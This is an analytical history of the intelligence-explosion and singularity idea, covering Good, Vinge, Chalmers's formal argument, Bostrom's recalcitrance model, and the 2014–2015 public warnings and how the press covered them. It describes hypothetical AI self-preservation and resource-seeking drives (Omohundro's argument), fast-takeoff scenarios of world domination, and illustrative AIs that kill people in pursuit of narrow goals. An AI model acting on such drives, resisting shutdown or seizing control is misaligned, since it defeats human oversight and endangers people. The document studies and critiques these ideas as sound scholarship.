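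In a 2007 post for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky tried to separate these meanings into Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's event horizon and Good's intelligence explosion. The modest forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, predicting the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both Vinge's claim that the future becomes unpredictable and Good's claim that progress will speed up. Yudkowsky complained about people who mashed all three into "Singularity paste". His own institute had contributed to the mixing, since it had "Singularity" in its name and ran a conference that Kurzweil had co-founded.

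In February 2011, *Time* put this mixture of hardware forecasts and self-improving AI on its cover, under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Within a paragraph, Grossman wrote that computers would get faster until they matched people, and would then speed up further because they would take over their own development. He quoted Good's paragraph, again without the condition that the machine be docile. The article took its date from the hardware trend and most of its drama from self-improvement, but readers could not tell that these were separate arguments, or that one could fail without the other.

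The cover brought the idea a large audience. On the same day, The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) described a fringe topic that had become mainstream. In *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, a writer for Reason was "mildly startled" to see the headline in an airport and wondered, half joking, whether the subject was now past its best. Much of what this audience read was about living for ever. Grossman covered the risk from AI in one short passage, mentioning that the Singularity Institute wanted AI to be friendly.

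### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

The Singularity Summit conference was first held in 2006. Peter Thiel, a former chief executive of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, funded it and advised the institute. By 2010 its speakers included an expert on the minds of grey parrots, a professor of emergency medicine and a stage magician. People handed out pamphlets about floating cities. Grossman described the atmosphere as a blend of "Davos and UFO convention", and found that life extension was the most discussed subject after AI.

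Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer from London who had retrained in neuroscience, was one of the speakers that August. He spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that can do any intellectual task a person can. Some researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought, and others were trying to copy the brain's physical wiring. Hassabis proposed a middle course of borrowing the brain's general methods, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep. The talk focused on building the first AGI rather than on programs that redesign themselves.

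The talk was also a way to reach Thiel. According to the journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. His opening slide carried the logo of DeepMind, a company nobody had yet mentioned in public. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which follows an account in the *New York Times*, reports that the two spoke at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet him the next day with his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and went on to invest about $2.25 million.

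Hodson says Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million raised, or about 70 per cent of DeepMind's first funding. The £1.4 million matches the earlier figure at the exchange rate of the time. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson.

The conference clearly connected the founder with the investor, but a belief in an intelligence explosion is harder to establish as the reason for the investment. Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because the economy needed new technology. That would be a reason to back an AGI company, but it concerns growth more than machines that redesign themselves. Chess and a persuasive pitch evidently mattered too.

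Legg brought concern about the risk to DeepMind. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, was mainly about how to define and measure intelligence in machines, but near the end he asked whether building such machines was a good idea. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was also worried about AI. He took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, but his fund invested in two later ones and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Some retellings overstate his part by pairing him with Thiel as the people who funded DeepMind.

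### The panel at Asilomar

AI researchers had mostly ignored the singularity until its popularity made that difficult. In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He told the *New York Times* that sooner or later the field would have to make some statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, mentioned a sense of urgency among non-experts, citing Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it as an example.

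AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They conferred by email and telephone for months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. (AAAI dates the meeting to 21 and 22 February, the newspaper to the 25th.) One group discussed the long-term fears, another nearer problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and a third law and ethics.

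Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term fears wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were. Some panelists instead asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish the forms it might take. The interim report contains no argument for the skepticism, and the closest it comes is a remark that AI researchers themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect the first very capable machine late, but it has no bearing on what such a machine could do.

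On Sunday 26 July 2009 the *New York Times* put the meeting on its front page under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which nearly reversed the finding. The article itself reported more accurately that the researchers had generally discounted powerful centralised superintelligences and were more concerned about criminals, lost jobs and robots that kill autonomously. The panel had hoped to calm the public, but the article helped introduce readers to the idea of self-improving AI by explaining Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity in plain sentences. It also quoted Horvitz comparing the movement's ideas with the Rapture.

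The panel was also more divided than a summary could show. In a 2009 post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story" and described a conversation with the panelist David McAllester. McAllester expected an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer bootstraps itself to a better self and then repeats the process. He wouldn't commit to a date but thought it could happen within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually, while Fortnow thought it never would.

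About five years later, Horvitz's co-chair, Bart Selman, recalled in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist". He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. This too was evidence about the path to human-level AI, and neither the panel's doubts nor the later change of mind came from examining the self-improvement loop.

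### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. An invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit led him to write *The Singularity*, which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2010. He regretted that academics had left the subject to Internet forums and popular books, and suspected that they had avoided it because it seemed speculative.

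Chalmers used AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument then goes:

1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

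Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition this narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if "defeater" meant anything that prevents a singularity.

He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster.

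For the second premise he relied on what he called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't make the children geniuses. Emulating a brain more accurately yields the same brain. But a better learning algorithm or a longer training run may produce a better mind.

The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers named the assumption Good had left unstated the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need the disputed notion of general intelligence. Take any ability *G*, such as skill at programming, and let *G*′ be the highest level of *G* that a system can give to something it creates. Suppose people can build a system with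 δ times as much *G* as they have, where δ is greater than 1, and that *G*′ rises at least in proportion to *G* among its descendants. Each generation then multiplies *G* by at least δ. A hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log δ generations, or 7 if each generation doubles *G* and 49 if each increases it by a tenth.

If each gain is instead half the one before, growth soon slows to almost nothing. In Chalmers's example, the first gain is 10 per cent, and the last machine is only about 21 per cent better than the starting point.

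An explosion in *G* also matters only to the extent that other abilities rise with it. Chalmers thought that the ability to do science was more likely to rise with design skill than the ability to be happy was. He called the failure of other abilities to rise with *G* a correlation obstacle, and distinguished it from structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, and from defeaters.

He argued only briefly against diminishing returns, writing that small differences in people's design ability seem to make large differences in what they design. His example was Turing, who was not so far above the average person in ability but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing drew on generations of mathematics and many other people were building computers in the 1940s, so the example credits him with the work of a community.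 Hanson had made the same point about Engelbart.

Chalmers thought that if a singularity did not happen, the most likely reason would be that people had decided against building such machines. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Vinge had reached the same conclusion about bans in 1993.

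Chalmers also separated the case for an intelligence explosion from Kurzweil's timetable. He believed that software was the bottleneck, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

### Twenty-six replies

The journal invited commentaries, and Chalmers replied to all 26 in a later paper. By his count, four writers thought a singularity likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright. These counts don't represent academic opinion in general, because the contributors had agreed to write about the subject and included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Schmidhuber and a researcher from the Singularity Institute. But nine were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers, which would have been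 hard to imagine ten years earlier.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements converges on a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each new system as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the improvements can't shrink below that. His logic was right, but the definition doesn't make such systems possible. Chalmers agreed that people could question the premise that each system can build the next, but he thought McDermott's formal point gave no reason to do so.

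Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that these were much too slow. At three IQ points a decade, 300 years would bring 90 points, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought society's dependence on the Internet a more pressing subject. Chalmers's answer, unlike his main argument, did not depend on an explosion being probable. He said that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave thousands free to think about the Internet.

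A teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised a clever objection. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggested that the proportionality thesis probably fails for teaching because pupils' brains have limits. Defenders of the intelligence explosion have to show that designing machines is different in this respect, and Good's paragraph does not show this.

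Chalmers's precision had less effect on the debate than he had hoped. Only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged with his premises in detail, and he recorded "a mild disappointment" that none of the 26 had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might be decisive. Some philosophers also questioned how precise he was. On the site of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. The printed paper defines them, but only by comparison with people and mice.

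Chalmers's article gave philosophers a journal paper by a well-known colleague to cite and argue with when discussing the intelligence explosion. The Australian National University's record of the article lists 427 citations.

### A volume, a centre and a warning

In 2012 the scientific publisher Springer released *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. It reprinted the Asilomar panel's findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), so the book contained both the hypothesis and the panel's 2009 scepticism about it. It included no fuller explanation of the panel's reasons.

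The same year Rees, who had once placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the visionary fringe, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI was one of the centre's subjects, alongside engineered diseases and extreme climate change. A founder did not have to think an intelligence explosion likely, only serious enough to study, which was the standard Chalmers had proposed to Dennett.

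In December 2012, Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* listed the new centre, the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as evidence that many people now thought the subject deserved more than derision. Three small institutes are limited evidence of that, but two of them belonged to old and famous universities, where journalists and officials could now consult professors rather than members of a mailing list.

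Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) was written for general readers. The title adapts Good's line about the last invention, and the subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, echoes Vinge. Barrat, who had made documentaries, opened with a scene in which an AI on an isolated supercomputer rewrites its own program, grows far more intelligent than its makers and begins to think about escaping.

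Vinge had not explained why a machine would try to escape. Barrat took an explanation from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and improve its own design. A machine built only to win at chess, for example, can't win if someone has switched it off. General readers could therefore take the danger seriously without believing that machines would have malice or human emotions. The argument does assume a system that pursues a fixed goal and plans far ahead, which no program in 2013 did outside a narrow task.

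Barrat described much the same runaway process that Kurzweil had presented to the public, but with extinction as the outcome instead of immortality. He also restored Good's condition that the machine be docile, which both *Time* and Chalmers had left out when they quoted Good. But he presented the runaway as something Good had proved, even though Chalmers had identified the missing premise in Good's argument three years earlier.

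## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the public warnings of 2014 and 2015

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) devoted a chapter to whether machines get better at design as fast as the work gets harder, a question that Good had passed over and Chalmers had singled out. He called the difficulty of improving a machine "recalcitrance" and expressed the rate of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

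Bostrom also avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations". He used Good's term "intelligence explosion" instead and, unlike Kurzweil, did not base his argument on growth curves. When he quoted Good's paragraph, he kept Good's condition that the machine be docile.

Bostrom told an interviewer, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he had wanted to draw attention to the risk and to make enough progress on it that others could see specific research projects to take up. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he warns that many of the book's points are "probably wrong" and that nothing in it implies a breakthrough is near.

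### A formula with an unknown in it

Takeoff, as Bostrom defines it, begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the reference works and computers of 2014. It ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A slow takeoff would give governments time to train experts, negotiate treaties and replace their early plans with better ones. During a fast one, Bostrom wrote, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost".

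To estimate the speed, he proposed this relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. The only way to find a system's recalcitrance is to divide the effort by the improvement it brought, so the relation is true by definition, as Katja Grace noted in *Superintelligence 6*, an October 2014 post for an online reading group on the book. It can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies a value for recalcitrance.

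An example shows how much depends on that number. Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, so the effort equals its current intelligence, *I*. Let *I* start at 1, measure time in years, and write *R* for recalcitrance. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*R*.

If *R* stays at 2, the rate is *I*/2 and growth is exponential, like compound interest. If improvement gets easier as the machine gets more intelligent, with *R* = 2/*I*, the rate is *I*²/2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *I* goes to infinity at year two. If improvement gets much harder, with *R* = 2*I*², the rate is 1/(2*I*), which shrinks as *I* grows.

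| Recalcitrance | *I* after one year | *I* after four years | Years until *I* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/*I* (falls) | 2.0 | infinite since year two | 1.8 |
| 2 (constant) | 1.6 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 2*I*² (rises) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 99 |

All three machines start out improving by half a unit a year, because *R* is 2 in every case when *I* is 1. After a year they are still fairly close together, and since there is no agreed unit of intelligence, an observer might not be able to tell them apart. Yet one becomes ten times as intelligent in under two years, while another takes a century. If *R* = 2*I*, recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and the machine gains half a unit a year indefinitely. Growth speeds up if recalcitrance rises more slowly than that, and slows down if it rises faster.

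Nobody had measured recalcitrance for a machine near human level, because no such machine existed. Bostrom said his relation would remain "merely qualitative" until someone specified how to quantify its terms, and he conceded that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was "not yet well characterized". He also noted that physical limits on computing would stop any real machine short of infinity.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in a review that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity with no upper limit. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Bostrom's equations are a toy model, which he had described as "intended for illustration only", and that one could instead represent intelligence as a profile of many abilities. This defence is fair, but it means the equations are not evidence for any particular speed of improvement.

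### Why Bostrom expected it to be fast

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he admitted that no change of that size and speed had ever happened outside myth and religion. He argued partly that a promising machine would attract much more money and many more researchers, and that the machine would eventually contribute more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. He called this point the crossover.

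Bostrom's worked example assumes that constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which requires recalcitrance to fall as capacity rises. At the crossover, the machine contributes as much as the humans do, so the total effort has doubled. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover, and the equation gives infinity at 18 months.

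The 18-month figure came from Moore's law combined with advances in software. But Moore's law shows falling recalcitrance only if the effort behind it was constant, and chip makers were putting increasing resources into it. Recalcitrance stayed the same if effort doubled as often as capacity did, and rose if effort doubled more often. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argues that both Bostrom and Chalmers rely on assumptions about growth that they haven't supported. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper, he holds that better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence over the past fifty years, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

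Bostrom also argued that recalcitrance might drop around human level, because easy gains could still be available. He imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. Within a few weeks it would master the Library of Congress and know far more than any person. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more computing power for a program that runs on a personal computer. Progress across the field might also be held up by a single missing insight, and finding it would take the machine from below human level to far above it.

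A comment under Grace's post pointed out a weakness in the library example by asking why a machine that could read so fast wouldn't have read most of the Internet before reaching human level. Developers later trained language models on vast amounts of Internet text while the models were still well below human ability at most work, so a machine would already have made that gain by the time it reached human level. Bostrom had anticipated the same difficulty with hardware. He allowed that the first human-level machine might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply multiply by a thousand.

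Grace also tried to picture the crossover at a real company. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would be strong only if Google supplied most of what its own engineers use. Grace then used renewable energy to test whether more effort reliably brings faster progress. Public funding rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but several measures of progress continued in nearly straight lines. She looked only briefly at some charts for this one technology, though she had picked it before seeing the results.

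Two other objections appear in Brundage's review. Hanson repeated his view that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is "no one place to improve it" and one project is unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. He suggested that human intelligence may face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

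MIRI answered a similar point from Davis by arguing that machines have advantages no animal has, above all speed. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. MIRI granted that speed helps less if a discovery first requires building a huge particle accelerator. In Bostrom's terms, slow experiments are a source of recalcitrance that faster thinking doesn't remove.

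Later analysts could make the estimate more explicit, but they still had to assume the inputs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a roughly 60 per cent chance that software improvements would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a roughly 20 per cent chance that they would compress ten or more. Those figures depend on its assumptions, including those about whether progress would accelerate at all.

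Takeoff speed mattered to Bostrom because, if a takeoff takes days, the leading project will almost certainly finish before any rival starts and may then be able to dominate the world. Its system's goals would shape what follows. Bostrom argued that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. Brundage gave the example of a system as intelligent as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass. Bostrom also argued, as Omohundro had, that most goals give a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He therefore concluded in the preface that people would probably get only one chance to set the goals correctly.

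A slow takeoff would weaken that conclusion, since people could find mistakes and fix them. But it wouldn't make research on control pointless, because that research might take decades too. Brundage took this position, finding the book's case for starting safety research persuasive even though he thought an intelligence explosion was unproven.

### The warnings

Several of the people who warned the public about AI in 2014 already knew Bostrom's work. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Musk, Russell and Tegmark for discussions, along with Hassabis, Legg and Tallinn. This doesn't show that they agreed with him, but the warnings were hardly independent of one another. The warnings also varied considerably in how much of the argument they included.

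| Date | Statement | Treatment of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, newspaper article | States the mechanism |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk, two tweets | Names superintelligence only |
| 8 October 2014 | Musk, San Francisco | Names the mechanism without explaining it |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk, MIT | Danger only |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking, BBC interview | States the mechanism |
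| January 2015 | Open letter after the Puerto Rico meeting | None in the letter, some in its attachment |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates, Reddit | Names superintelligence only |
| February and March 2015 | Altman, two blog posts | States the mechanism |

The earliest of these warnings came out before Bostrom's book and was prompted by the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote it with Stuart Russell, the only AI researcher of the four and co-author of a leading AI textbook. An earlier version was circulating by 22 April, when Wei quoted from it in *We should take Skynet seriously*. Most people cite The Independent's version, *Stephen Hawking*, which named only the most famous author in its headline.

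The article covered the mechanism in one sentence. It credited Good with realising that superhuman machines "could repeatedly improve their design even further", and Vinge with calling the result a "singularity". The word "could" was more careful than Good's "unquestionably". The article argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, which is a reason to think superhuman machines are possible but not evidence of how quickly they would improve. It then complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. The institutes it listed included the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, one of the article's four authors, had co-founded.

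Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, brought Bostrom's book to a much larger public. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces two of his tweets dated 3 August, though Live Science dates the first to 2 August. In one, Musk recommended *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other, he hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software, so the image is of people being replaced by something they started, but it doesn't explain how the replacement would become so capable.

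Musk came closer to the mechanism on 8 October (*Elon Musk*, International Business Times), when he told the writer Walter Isaacson on stage in San Francisco that AI would have "a very bad effect" if it was involved in "recursive self-improvement" and had a goal harmful to humanity. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports that his example was a self-improving spam filter that decides the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people. The audience laughed. Musk had brought Yudkowsky's term to a magazine's business conference, along with both halves of Bostrom's argument, the growth in ability and the badly chosen goal. But he didn't explain how a spam filter would get better at improving itself, and the joke doesn't depend on that step.

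Sixteen days later, at an event for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, somebody asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI. He answered that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulation, perhaps both national and international. He compared AI developers to a man in a story who draws a pentagram, brings holy water and is sure he can control the demon. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself. The transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* includes no explanation of why AI would be so dangerous. The demon comparison illustrates overconfidence about control, which was part of Bostrom's worry, but not the idea of machines that design machines.

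Hawking's interview with the BBC was partly about the new Intel-built system he used to speak. He said the primitive AI of the day had been very useful, but "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him explaining that such an AI would start to develop without human help and "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) has a fuller version, in which he added that people couldn't compete because slow biological evolution limits them.

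Hawking's statement is Good's argument in plain terms. It is also more confident than the article he had signed in May, which used "could" instead of "would". In the example with three machines, "an ever increasing rate" fits the two whose recalcitrance stays constant or falls, but not the one whose recalcitrance rises steeply. Hawking therefore asserted something Bostrom had left open, and he gave no grounds for it.

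Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave his view in response to a stranger's question during a Reddit question session. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) dates his answer to 28 January. The question, which Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reprints, was how big an existential threat "machine superintelligence" would be and whether encrypting the Internet could protect people from it. The questioner used the word before Gates did. Gates ignored the part about encryption and said that he agreed with Musk. He expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. Steady work by human engineers could produce this sequence without a feedback loop.

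Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts, both titled *Machine intelligence*, that explained the mechanism in more detail than any of the other statements. In the February post he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's book. He thought self-improving software would improve exponentially, so progress might look slow and then shoot upwards. Constant recalcitrance would produce exponential improvement, but he didn't argue for that assumption. He did say the change might be so gradual that people barely noticed it, an uncertainty that Hawking's interview had left out.

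In March Altman suggested, among other safeguards, that governments might require a person to approve each round of self-improvement before software could begin the next. This rule assumed that the danger came from the self-improvement loop, and it was more specific than the call for oversight Musk had made at MIT. By the end of the year Altman and Musk had helped to found their own laboratory, OpenAI.

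### "Robust and beneficial"

In the first days of January 2015, Tegmark and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with economists, lawyers and people from the institutes that studied existential risk, and kept journalists out. The open letter that followed recommends research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". It doesn't mention superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or human extinction.

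The letter shares some of its wording with the newspaper article of the previous May, including a passage on how everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. It omits the article's sentence about machines that repeatedly improve their own design. Instead, it describes an economic feedback loop like Kurzweil's, in which small performance gains are worth large sums of money and so attract more investment in research.

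Tegmark later explained in *Life 3.0* (2017) that the organisers wanted people to stop arguing about how worried they should be and agree on research they could start at once. Many AI researchers thought Russell and Bostrom's fears were misplaced, and the Asilomar panel had been sceptical when asked directly about an intelligence explosion. "Robust" was a word that engineers already used. The research agenda attached to the letter defined it plainly, saying that the benefits should be guaranteed and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A researcher working on self-driving cars could agree to that without holding any view about the long-term future of AI.

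The letter's wording attracted people who would not have signed a warning. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, signed it, as did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Hawking, Musk and the founders of DeepMind. The agenda also divided robustness into questions they could work on, such as whether a system meets its specification, whether the specification was the right one, and whether people can still correct the system after they have got something wrong. Within days Musk had pledged $10 million for such research.

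"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the agenda attached to the letter, still included the intelligence explosion. Its discussion of long-term control presents the idea as a possibility worth studying and quotes the 2009 panel's scepticism. Most people who heard about the letter probably never opened the attachment.

The letter left out Bostrom's reason for doing the research early, which was that there might be no time for it once a takeoff had begun. Without that argument, the letter could call the work timely only because AI was progressing and affecting more of society, which is equally true of many technologies that people regulate after they arrive. The letter also recommended only research, although Musk had called for government oversight ten weeks earlier. The word "beneficial" left open who would benefit and who would decide.

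Hawking and Musk also signed a letter in the summer of 2015 that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and the two letters are easily confused. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of British newspapers, begins its account of 2015 with the weapons letter and omits the January one. The weapons letter concerned machines that people could build within years and that did not depend on self-improvement. Signing the January letter did not commit anyone to a view on self-improvement either, so the signatures do not show how many AI researchers expected an intelligence explosion.

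## How newspapers reported the idea and how AI researchers answered, 2011 to 2018

Newspapers had begun to write more about AI several years before the warnings of 2014 and 2015 made headlines. Fast and Horvitz (2017) measured the change in the *New York Times* in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. (Horvitz had set up the sceptical Asilomar panel of 2009.) They searched the more than 3 million articles the newspaper published from January 1986 to spring 2016 and kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in total. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, judged whether it was really about AI and how optimistic it was, and used a list to mark the hopes and fears it contained.

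The share of articles that mentioned AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009, so Musk and Hawking can't have started the rise. Fast and Horvitz called the cause unclear but noted that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and the newspaper's front-page story about Asilomar. Over the whole period, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of people losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The link between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. The keywords that distinguished AI articles from 2010 to 2015 included "doomsday", "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups".

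The result on loss of control rests on few cases. Fast and Horvitz found 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could change the figure for any one year. They also counted a paragraph even if only one of its three readers marked it as expressing the fear. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two readers to agree removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the true cases. If the single-reader error rate was the same for loss of control, about forty of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. A program trained on the same labels found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, though it may have reproduced the readers' mistakes.

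The category was also broad. Its examples were Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*, so a paragraph about a rebellious robot counted as much as one about a program that redesigns itself. Fast and Horvitz had separate labels for a good and a bad singularity but left both out of their account of the trends. One of their examples of growing fear is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on research, which matches the newspaper's report on Asilomar, where most of the panel had doubted that people would lose control. The study is good evidence that this fear became more common in one newspaper, but it doesn't measure how often reporters explained self-improvement.

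British readers mostly encountered AI as something to buy. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen studied eight months of coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government and nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles, but that figure doesn't separate coverage of his warnings about AI from coverage of his car and rocket businesses.

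### Long explanations and short reports

The fullest popular account of the argument was *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay that Tim Urban published on his blog *Wait But Why* in January 2015. Urban started with Kurzweil's curves and went on to recursive self-improvement. He imagined a program that understands the world about as well as a four-year-old and, less than three hours later, is 170,000 times more intelligent than a person. In the second part, a program built to produce handwritten notes kills everyone so that it can keep producing them. The essay covered both the growth in ability and the badly chosen goal, and explained that a machine could kill people without hating them. Urban's example of rapid growth depends on each improvement coming more easily than the last, but he gave far less attention to whether that would happen than to the example itself. He also presented Kurzweil's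 curves and Good's loop as parts of one story, as *Time* had done in 2011.

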